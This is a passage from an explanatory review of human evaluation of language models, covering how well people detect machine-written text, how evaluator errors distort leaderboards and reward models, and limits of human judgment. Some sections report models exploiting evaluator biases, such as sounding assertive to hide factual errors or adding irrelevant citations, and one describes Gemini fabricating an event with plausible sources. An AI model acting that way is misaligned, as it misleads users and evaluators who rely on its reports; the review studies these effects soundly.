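| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, avoiding known giveaways | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0 of 60 |

Paraphrasing made no noticeable difference. The drop for o1-pro is almost entirely due to one reader, who detected 17% of its ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

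The majority vote was still accurate because the other evaluators looked at different things. One noticed which names recurred, another how natural the quotations sounded, and a third how well the article flowed. Their mistakes were therefore fairly independent, as an accurate majority vote requires.

Five people are enough to show that the skill exists but not how common it is. Half of the articles they read were machine-written, and a "machine-written" verdict would be less reliable if that share were lower. At the GPT-4o detection and false-alarm rates in the table, an individual reader's "machine-written" verdict is right about 97% of the time when half of the articles are machine-written, but only about three quarters of the time when one in ten is.

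### Weak, outdated and imagined cues

The kind of cue a reader relies on helps explain both the failures and the successes. Some cues, such as vocabulary, are real but weak. Machines overuse words like "crucial" and "delve", but people use them too. The five frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, and it also appeared in 31% of the explanations for human articles that the readers wrongly flagged as machine-written.

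A weak cue becomes useful when combined with others. If nine independent cues are each right 65% of the time, the majority of them will be right 83% of the time. A long article has room for many such cues, whereas a 50-word profile may contain one or two. The weight given to each cue also matters, and a list of cues doesn't provide it. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide based on the readers' own clues, it detected at most 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones.

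Other cues were once reliable but are now out of date. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so either name was a good clue. It didn't help with o1-pro, which tended to use the names of real people. Bad grammar may also have been a useful clue once, since it's reasonable to expect it from a primitive text generator, but by the time of the profile experiments it was a sign of a human author.

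Readers also rely on cues that they wrongly think are informative, such as mentions of family in the profiles. This is close to apophenia, except that the texts do differ and readers have picked a feature that doesn't distinguish human from machine writing.

All of these can feel equally convincing to the person using them. To tell them apart, a reader has to check guesses against who actually wrote the texts. People who edit machine writing every day know the source of much of what they read, which is probably how the frequent users learned. Text found through ordinary browsing seldom has a reliable label. According to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), more exposure to mixed human and machine content online doesn't improve detection and may even make machine text seem more human.

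### Learning from the right answers

Brief training has had modest effects. Clark and colleagues tested three kinds on 1,170 new crowd workers, who tried to tell GPT-3's text from human text. One group read instructions on which features to trust, another practised on three texts and then saw the answers with explanations, and the third did the same with three pairs of texts. Their accuracy was 52%, 55% and 53%, respectively. Only practice with single texts improved accuracy significantly over no training, and the improvement was not significant within any single genre. This practice also doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content and raised the share of "definitely" answers from 50% to 65%, a larger increase than in accuracy.

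In one of the profile experiments, Jakesch and colleagues told half of the participants after every judgment whether they had been right. The feedback made no difference, and neither did a bonus for accuracy in another experiment.

Feedback worked much better in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), which tested 254 Czech speakers on 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. In every pair, one passage was the original continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's. People who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those who got their results only at the end. The feedback group's trend rose from a little over 50% on the first pairs to about 75% on the last, although accuracy varied a lot from pair to pair.

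Feedback also made participants rely less on how easy a passage was to read. They tended to assume that the passage they found easier was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when this assumption held as when it didn't. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4. Participants without feedback were least accurate at the top of the confidence scale, where they scored below 50%.

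Several people in the group without feedback were wrong fairly consistently. Luck will produce a few very low scores in a group this size, but someone who is reliably wrong has noticed a real difference between the human and machine passages and mixed up which is which. That person would become a good detector by learning to reverse their answers. The feedback group had no such people, presumably because its members dropped their theories early.

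Feedback may have helped in one experiment and not in the other mainly because the cues differed in strength. If a cue points the right way for 60% of texts, someone who gets feedback on 12 texts, as in the profile experiment, has a one-in-three chance of seeing it succeed on six or fewer and concluding that it's useless. A cue no better than chance will succeed on seven or more of the 12 about 39% of the time. It takes roughly 100 answers to measure a cue's success rate to within ten percentage points, and more if the reader is considering many cues at once. A cue that is right 90% of the time can be recognized much sooner.

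GPT-4o's passages probably contained stronger cues. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely next word, and one of its passages is mostly a mushroom expert listing what he loves about mushrooms. The models in the profile experiment had trained on tens of thousands of real profiles, which would have removed many such cues. Comparing two passages side by side is also easier than judging one alone.

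How often the Czech participants used AI had no clear relationship with their accuracy, with or without feedback. The frequent users in the study of articles had more specific experience, since they worked on the wording of machine-written text.

### Texts from newer models

Machine-written text in 2026 still contains plenty of evidence of its origin. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked recent language models who had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Many of the documents came from older models, but accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower on a set of stories newer than the detectors' training data.

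Human and machine stories can also differ in their narrative choices, which a reader looking for words like "delve" would miss. *StoryScope* (2026) describes fiction by these choices instead of its wording, and classifiers using them still separated human from machine stories after edits for style, with a score of 93.9 out of 100.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an excellent detector, but it sometimes gave a bad reason for judging a text to be human, namely that a date in the text fell before the era of language models. On texts in which a machine had written up or polished a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it gave this reason.

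Recent results for people are mixed, and most of the experiments used older models than Desai and colleagues tested. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. Several others in the review concluded that people couldn't tell the difference, but some of these had only seven or eight evaluators, too few to rule out that a minority of people can.

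The instructions a model receives may matter as much as its age. For *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) collected relationship advice from 530 people and an equal number of texts from GPT-4. Another 428 people rated how human each text seemed, and the researchers averaged the three or four ratings per text. A randomly chosen human text was rated more human than a randomly chosen GPT-4 text about 83% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers told both people and GPT-4 that their text should come across as human. The instruction made GPT-4's texts seem much more human, but it did not make people's texts seem more human.

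This may also be why crowd workers did so badly at recognizing text from GPT-3, a weaker model than GPT-4. GPT-3 was imitating human examples, whereas GPT-4 without special instructions wrote in its own recognizable style. Tests on a chatbot's default style will therefore overestimate how well people detect machine-written text when someone is trying to hide its source.

### Telling the author and judging the text

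Accuracy at this task doesn't measure skill at judging quality. The name Emily may reveal who wrote an article, but it doesn't make the article worse. If a model wrote exactly as good novelists do, even an expert critic would be right only half the time. A score of 50% suggests the reader lacks skill only if the texts differ in a way readers could notice, as the profiles did.

People can fail to identify machine text and still prefer it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers correctly identified the authorship of poems 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that Sears and Weisberg found something similar with short stories and 1,682 participants. Readers liked the machine's stories more, particularly when they wrongly believed that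 a person had written them. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, adds that this preference lasted only until readers learned who had really written the stories.

Researchers hide whether a person or a machine wrote a text so that this won't affect the ratings. This doesn't work if a reader recognizes machine text anyway and marks it down for that reason, so people who are good at spotting machine text could be worse judges of quality.

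UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes an experiment in which writing experts thought people's stories were better than those of an AI given simple instructions, while many everyday readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on authors' books, the experts often preferred its writing too. Knowing who wrote each story isn't enough to tell which group has better judgment, because both groups were judging quality rather than guessing authorship.

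## What these errors do to model rankings and model training

When developers combine thousands of evaluators' answers into a ranking or a reward model, random errors partly cancel out, but they still make differences between models look smaller than they are. Errors that mostly go in the same direction don't cancel out, and a model trained on those answers can learn to exploit the errors.

### How random error shrinks a lead

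Suppose that model A gives the better response in a fraction w of all pairs, and that evaluators pick the wrong response with probability e, whichever model wrote it. Model A then wins when it is better and the evaluator is right, and also when it is worse and the evaluator is wrong:

observed win rate = (1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = e + (1 − 2e)w

If model A is better in 60% of pairs and evaluators have an error rate e of 20%, A wins 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 56% of the votes. An error rate of 20% is realistic, since it corresponds to the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. As long as e is below 50%, the better model stays ahead, but its lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

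A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. A test at the usual 5% significance level that should detect a real lead 80% of the time needs about

n = 1.96 / (observed win rate − 0.5)²

comparisons. A slightly more exact formula gives these figures for a model that is better in 60% of pairs:

| Error rate | Observed win rate | Lead on Arena's scale | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 points | 194 |
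| 10% | 58% | 56 points | 304 |
| 20% | 56% | 42 points | 543 |
| 30% | 54% | 28 points | 1,224 |
| 40% | 52% | 14 points | 4,903 |

Position bias has the same effect when researchers randomize the order. If 72% of votes in Copilot Arena went to the top completion regardless of its content, half of those votes would go to the worse completion. The error rate would be 36%, and detecting a given lead would take about 13 times as many votes as without errors.

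The formula assumes that evaluators make mistakes equally often on every pair, but they are less consistent on close ones. Suppose half of the pairs are clear and evaluators never get them wrong, while the other half are close and evaluators get 40% of them wrong. The average error rate is still 20%. If A is better in 70% of the clear pairs and 50% of the close ones, it wins 60% of the votes, which matches the share of all pairs in which it is better. If those two percentages are swapped, A is still better in 60% of all pairs but wins only 52% of the votes. The second case is probably more typical of two strong models, because both handle easy requests well.

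### When more votes increase false confidence

More votes don't help when most errors favour the same model. Suppose A is better in 52% of pairs, but evaluators favour B's longer answers, which lowers A's measured win rate to 48%. With 100 votes, a researcher has about a 6% chance of concluding that B is significantly better. The chance rises to 24% with 1,000 votes and 98% with 10,000. At 10,000 votes, the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 49%, which excludes the correct value of 52%.

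A confidence interval covers only the variation that would appear if the researcher collected more votes in the same way. To find a bias that evaluators share, the researcher has to change the comparison, for example by swapping the order of the answers or comparing answers of equal length.

### More items or more evaluators per item

If evaluators make mistakes independently, a researcher who can pay for 900 judgments learns more about which model is better from one judgment on each of 900 pairs than from three on each of 300. Suppose each evaluator is wrong 20% of the time and one model is better in 60% of pairs. A majority of three evaluators is wrong only 10.4% of the time, so the better model wins 57.9% of the majority votes. Detecting its lead then takes about 310 pairs, or 930 judgments, compared with 543 judgments when each pair gets one. New pairs help more because they average out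 both evaluators' mistakes and the luck of which prompts the researcher picked.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found the same with real data. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three people judging each translated document. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these judgments and counted a ranking as stable only if every statistically significant difference between systems in one study went in the same direction in a second. For a fixed number of judgments, one judgment per document produced more stable rankings than two judgments on half as many documents.

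Rankings became even more stable when the same person judged every system's translation of a given document. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations freely. It helps because a strict evaluator lowers every system's score on that document, whereas free assignment can give one system more than its share of strict evaluators.

The final ranking of systems can be reliable even when individual judgments are quite unreliable. Pairs of English–Chinese evaluators ranked the systems very differently on single documents, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29. (Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.) When the researchers ranked the systems over all the documents both people had judged, tau rose to 0.85.

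Several evaluators per item are worth the cost if a researcher wants to know how opinion is divided. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models that imitate human labels, such as whether a comment is toxic. One model's answers had exactly the same distribution as people's, while the other's were partly noise. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably showed the first model to be better.

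The number of ratings needed, and the best number per item, depended on the scoring method. Accuracy measures only whether a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer, while total variation compares the full split of answers. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 95% of the time, its most common answer matches theirs, so it scores well on accuracy, but it scores poorly on total variation. For a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, accuracy needed about 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rating per conversation. Total variation needed only 500, with 80 people rating each conversation.

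Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five evaluators per item are often too few, and that researchers often need more than ten. This is good advice for measuring the spread of opinion, but their own results favour using more items to measure accuracy.

The simulation also overstates how well small sets of items work. At 80 raters per conversation, 500 ratings cover only six conversations. Six are enough in the simulation because the worse model is somewhat wrong about every item. A real model may handle most topics well but fail on medical questions, and six conversations could easily include no medical questions.

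### When one person judges many items

The calculations so far treat every judgment as independent, but one person usually judges many items. If someone likes short answers and model A writes them, all of that person's judgments lean towards A. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of judgments:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of judgments, m is how many each person makes, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person due to that person's leanings. Even with a ρ of 0.05, 1,000 judgments from 20 people who judge 50 pairs each are worth only about 290 independent ones, while 1,000 from 200 people who judge five pairs each are worth about 830.

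*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) estimated how ignoring this affects the number of ratings needed. It used a dataset of social media comments in which the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, and again compared a model that matched people's answers with one that was partly wrong. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation drew ratings for each comment separately, and 2,500 when it kept each person's ratings in a batch together.

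The true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, because the researchers tried only a few budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. Part of it may come from the comments, since the second simulation drew whole batches of comments as well as people. In another dataset, where all 123 people had rated the same 350 conversations, accounting for who gave each rating raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 at 5,000 ratings. A researcher who ignores the dependence between ratings from the same person will therefore report too small a p-value. To correct for it, researchers need to know which ratings each person gave, and public datasets often leave this out.

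### Repeating whole evaluations

Riley and colleagues' simulated studies all drew on the same 13 translators, so they probably overstate how stable a ranking would be with new evaluators. The ReproHum project tests this directly by having other laboratories repeat published human evaluations. Each experiment covers one quality, such as fluency, on one dataset. Two laboratories are supposed to repeat it independently, using detailed information about the methods from the original researchers.

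Two overviews report recent results: Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, and Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They check, for each pair of systems, whether the repeat put the two in the same order as the original. The table covers 17 of the 27 repeats that the overviews count:

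| What evaluators judged | Orders confirmed, first repeat | Orders confirmed, second repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of cross-lingual summaries | 6 of 6 | – |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 3 of 3 | – |
| Clarity of texts generated from data | 12 of 15 | – |
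| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of long-document summaries | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Fluency of text from controlled generation | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Whether rewritten sentences keep the meaning | 6 of 15 | – |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 1 of 3 | – |

The 17 repeats confirmed 85 of 118 pairwise orders of the systems (72%), compared with about half if the systems were shuffled at random. Eight of the repeats confirmed every order they covered.

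When studies were repeated, scores often changed even if the ranking stayed the same. In the original study of questions about children's stories, the three sets of questions averaged 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 out of 5 for readability. The evaluators in the repeat ranked the sets in the same order but were stricter, giving averages of 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. A score of 4.1 in one study therefore can't be compared with a score of 4.1 in another.

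Other repeats failed because the new evaluators barely distinguished the systems. In the original study of scientific definitions, two evaluators agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions contained errors. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The original differences are far too large to be explained by which definitions happened to be chosen, so the two pairs of evaluators must have applied different standards or checked with different care. With only two people in each study, one unusual evaluator can decide the result.

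When two systems are nearly tied, a repeat study can reverse their order without the evaluation having failed. The repeats of the long-document summary study ranked two systems in different orders, but in the second repeat the systems' average ranks were almost equal, at 1.46 and 1.49. Riley and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by checking only the differences that were significant in the first study.

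The study of fact-checking explanations shows that mistakes can also happen after the judging. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated the study and found broadly the same pattern as the original, while a second laboratory confirmed only one of three orders. Both teams also tried to recalculate the published scores from the original evaluators' raw answers. Neither got the published figures, and their results didn't match each other.

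In 2025, when repeats of a study disagreed, the organizers had several language models judge the same texts to help find out which repeat was right. The natural check would have been another repeat with new people. If the models strongly agree with one another, with the original study and with one of the repeats, the organizers consider those results more likely to be correct. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models can agree simply because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer text.

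The 72% may be higher than a typical evaluation would achieve. Human evaluations rarely produce replicable results, which Gehrmann and colleagues blame on insufficient documentation, but ReproHum chose studies whose authors could supply the missing details. The original studies also date from 2018 to 2022, and today's best models may be closer in quality than the systems those studies compared.

### Narrow leads on public leaderboards

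Public leaderboards have far more votes than these studies, but the models they compare are much closer. It would take about 19,000 direct contests between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon to reliably detect the seven-point lead that Carbon had in November 2026.

When two models are nearly tied, a handful of votes can decide which comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) that removing two of about 57,000 votes from an older set of Arena data put a different model on top. They searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so removing two at random would rarely have this effect. The result shows that the top two models were effectively tied, but it is little evidence about the order of models further apart.

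When researchers fit Bradley-Terry scores, unexpected votes count for more than expected ones, because each vote pulls a model's score up or down in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a strong model loses to one of equal strength, the difference is 0.5. If it loses to a weak model that it should beat 95% of the time, the difference is 0.95. A misclick that gives the weak model the win therefore lowers the strong model's score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

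Random error can even change the order of models if they face different opponents. Suppose A and C are both 400 points stronger than W, and voters choose wrongly 10% of the time. A plays only W. It should win 91% of these contests but wins 83%, which implies a lead of only 272 points. C plays only M, which is halfway between C and W, and M also plays W. Each of these 200-point gaps shrinks to 154 points, so C appears to be 307 points ahead of W. C therefore ranks 35 points above A, although they are equally good. Real leaderboards mix opponents much more thoroughly, which should make the distortion smaller. Giving new models similar opponents would reduce it further.

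### Wu's experiment with wrong labels

When developers train a reward model, they can't check each label, so the model learns from the wrong ones too. To measure the effect, Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version of the data, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one based on Gemma 2 (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

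Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Wu also measured the reward margin, which is the average difference between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Reversing about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma halved the margin. Accuracy changed much less. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, which brought it down to chance level.

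The flip formula explains most of this difference. If 90% of evaluators prefer Response A, a well-fitted reward model gives A a margin of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. After someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, A wins 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 74% of the comparisons, and the margin falls to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The margin is about half as large, but A still gets the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change.

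A smaller margin is therefore not a serious problem in itself. It correctly reflects less consistent labels, and a developer who only picks the highest-scoring response would make the same choices if every score were halved. Reversing labels also changed the order of the scores, which matters more. With 10% of labels reversed, the DeBERTa model ranked the two responses differently from the uncorrupted model in 11% of test pairs, and with 30% reversed it did so in 20%.

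The real loss of accuracy was probably larger than the measured 4.5 points, because the test labels contain mistakes too. Crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed 63% of the time, which implies that about a quarter of the labels are wrong, if both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. By the flip formula, that error rate halves any difference in accuracy measured on the test set, so the real loss would be about nine points. It is therefore worth paying several evaluators to label each pair in a test set. If each label were the majority choice of five such evaluators, about 10% of labels would be wrong, and the measured loss would be about seven points.

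Wu estimates that only 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong, but notes that the reversed labels add to these errors. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing 16% of all labels at random raises the total to about 33% rather than 41%, because some reversals correct wrong labels.

### Reversing close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the reward signal intact, but reversing them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the DeBERTa model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on 40% of test pairs. Wu considers this especially worrying because people are less consistent on close pairs.

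Real evaluators would do less damage than this, because someone who can't decide between two responses picks each about half of the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the selected group. If evaluators had chosen at random on those pairs, reversing all their answers would have changed nothing, since the labels would still be random. The large effect suggests that the original labels contained a good deal of information. A small margin means only that a reward model gave two responses similar scores, and a person might still find the choice easy.

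### What wrong labels do to the chosen responses

To test whether the reversed labels made the final text worse, Wu used a language model to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64, a method called best-of-N selection. Wu then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected responses outscored a random pick. With half of the labels reversed, they scored no better than a random pick.

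That last result was almost inevitable, because reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information about what people prefer. The "gold" scorer was also a reward model trained on the same imperfect dataset, so the test shows how far the other models' choices departed from that model's scores, and people might have disagreed with both. Wu did not ask people to judge the chosen responses, and did not train a language model with the corrupted rewards.

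The experiment does show why developers shouldn't rely on a reward model's own scores to track progress. The highest score rose with the number of responses for every reward model, including those trained on random labels, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two. Even if the scores were pure noise with a normal distribution, the best of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

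### Biases that a reward model can learn

Random errors mostly make a reward model less certain, but a consistent bias becomes part of what the model rewards if the biased choices correlate with something in its input. When a reward model scores each response separately, its input doesn't include the order in which evaluators saw the responses, so if that order was random, their position bias acts as random error. If one model's responses were usually in the position evaluators favoured, however, the reward model may learn to favour that model's style. It can always learn evaluators' preference for longer responses, because length is part of the text.

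Selecting by reward then strengthens the bias. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of quality and a bonus for length, that the bonus has half the standard deviation of quality, and that length is unrelated to quality. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses, that response will on average be 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in quality, only slightly below the 2.3 expected without the bonus. But it will also be about one standard deviation longer than average, so evaluators with the same preference for length will overrate the improvement.

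## Whether human judgment can serve as the gold standard

An evaluator's answer can be wrong if human judgment measures a quality, as with facts, but not if it defines the quality, as with taste. Judging a translation falls in between, because nobody can look up the right score, yet a professional will usually judge better than an amateur.

### Facts, expert standards and taste

When a question has a checkable answer, people grade responses well if they are given that answer. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students used a reference answer to grade a language model's solutions to maths problems, and GPT-4o mini graded the same solutions. The students and GPT-4o mini agreed on 91% to 95% of the solutions, depending on the problem set.

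Evaluators who have to find the answer themselves make more mistakes. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), people recorded details of research papers, such as whether a person or a model had labelled the data, and other people checked the entries. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the checked entries with help from GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong. Many of the wrong entries listed a model as the source of labels that people had written, and automatic checks made similar mistakes.

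For translation or clinical advice, the standard is what competent practitioners would conclude with enough time and information. An individual expert can fall short of it, and the whole profession can be wrong, as when a trial shows that a recommended treatment doesn't work. Sometimes no available expert can apply the standard. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two evaluators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked chatbot responses that a model had revised. They marked some examples as unfamiliar and said they couldn't guarantee that the revisions had introduced no new faults.

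In matters of taste, the reader's preference is what the evaluation is meant to measure, though a misclick or position bias can still make the recorded answer wrong. The evaluators may also be the wrong people, for instance if they are students and the product is for pensioners.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants the right dose, sensible advice and a readable answer. An evaluator who gives the response one overall score has to combine these three qualities somehow.

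### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well overall scores reflect specific errors. They collected 900 texts, consisting of news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models from 2023 had written most of them, and people had written the rest. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. The researchers then estimated how much each error marked by the first group lowered the second group's score:

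| Error | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|
| Refuses a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Ignores formatting or length requirements | 0.76 |
| Includes irrelevant material | 0.60 |
| Repeats itself | 0.53 |
| States something false | 0.35 |
| Misrepresents information in the request | 0.21 |
| Contradicts itself, is harmful, has language errors or acts outside a chatbot's role | 0 |

Errors involving harmful text were rare in the sample, and the statistical method, Lasso regression, pulls the estimates for rare errors towards zero, so the zeros for harmful text don't show that people are indifferent to it.

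The low figure for false statements could mean that people don't mind them much or that they didn't notice them. A reader can see a refusal at once but has to look up a fact, and the people who gave the overall scores weren't told to check facts. Even the workers looking for errors agreed less about false statements (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance) than about refusals (0.94). The overall score is a poor measure of what people want if they don't notice false statements, but it is accurate if they notice and don't mind. In that case, a developer who wants truthful models needs a different target.

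Asking about each error separately didn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly rated these below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as false or self-contradictory more often, even though neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that workers formed a poor first impression and let it influence their other answers.

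The questions also influenced the overall scores. Workers who marked errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely than did the scores of workers who gave only an overall score. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 among workers who gave only an overall score, but MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66 among those who marked errors first. The gaps are small, but both sets of scores come from human evaluators, so calling human judgment the gold standard doesn't settle which set to use.

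### Assertive wording and factual errors

In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, marked errors in the responses. The researchers also checked a sample themselves, to find out how often the responses really contained errors. These are the shares of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

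| Instruction to the model | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although those responses had the most errors by the researchers' count. A developer who relied on the crowd workers would choose the style that was probably the least accurate.

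The effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style. The gap between the two counts is 17 percentage points larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 32 points. The researchers could also see how assertive each response was, and they expected a particular result. Cautious responses may have had a lower error rate partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

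People generally preferred assertive text. Assertiveness ratings from a third group correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, so a model trained on such scores could learn to sound more certain. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the Command model at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models differ in other ways.

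### Citations and other signs of reliability

Newer evidence comes from related tasks, not a repeat of this experiment. Citations, for example, can make a response look reliable, much as a confident tone can. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared responses from models that could search the web. Citations that supported a claim raised a response's chances of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

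*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of human evaluators. In two datasets, they preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalized responses whose citations didn't match the reference list. The two findings are compatible if people notice the faults they can see. A mismatch with the reference list is visible on the page, but evaluators have to open and read a source to find out whether it supports a claim.

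Oliveira and colleagues asked Gemini about an AI summit that had never taken place. Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources, but the sources covered only the general topics, not the summit.

Showing how uncertain a model is may counteract a confident tone, but it doesn't necessarily help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) answered questions with a language model's help and rated their confidence in their own answers from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 4.25 without information about uncertainty and 3.96 with the most effective display. However, the researchers found no significant sign that confidence fell more when the model was wrong than when it was right.

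Evaluators' opinions of AI can also affect factual judgments. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), how well people corrected AI-suggested labels varied with their attitudes towards AI, even though the task was objective. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference. More than half of the participants skipped the attitude survey, so the link with attitudes may not hold for all of them.

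### Items with more than one correct rating

Even a careful evaluator can't give the one correct answer to an item that has two. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues distinguish between a forced choice, which is the single answer an evaluator must give on a form, and a response set, which is all the answers the evaluator considers reasonable. If an evaluator is asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic and considers both answers reasonable, the response set is {yes, no}.

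Forcing a yes-or-no answer on ambiguous items can lead a researcher to choose the wrong LLM judge. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably be called either. Human evaluators who must say whether each comment is toxic give the 30 ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt and answer "no". Judge A correctly classifies all 100 comments as toxic, harmless or ambiguous, but answers "yes" to the ambiguous ones when it must choose. Judge B classifies the ambiguous comments as harmless and also misses five of the clearly toxic ones.

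| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people's forced choices | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Matches people's response sets | 100 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Finds comments that could reasonably count as toxic | 50 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

A researcher who compares forced choices will select Judge B. If a website then uses Judge B to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic, 35 of the 50 comments will stay online. With Judge A's response sets, the website could remove or keep the ambiguous comments, depending on its policy.

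Collecting more forced choices wouldn't reveal the problem. People answer "no" to 80 of the comments whether they would also have accepted "yes" for 30 of them or for none. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, researchers can recover response sets from forced choices only if the instructions say what to do when several answers are reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option for those cases would be enough here.

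The researchers then tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared forced choices. When they compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

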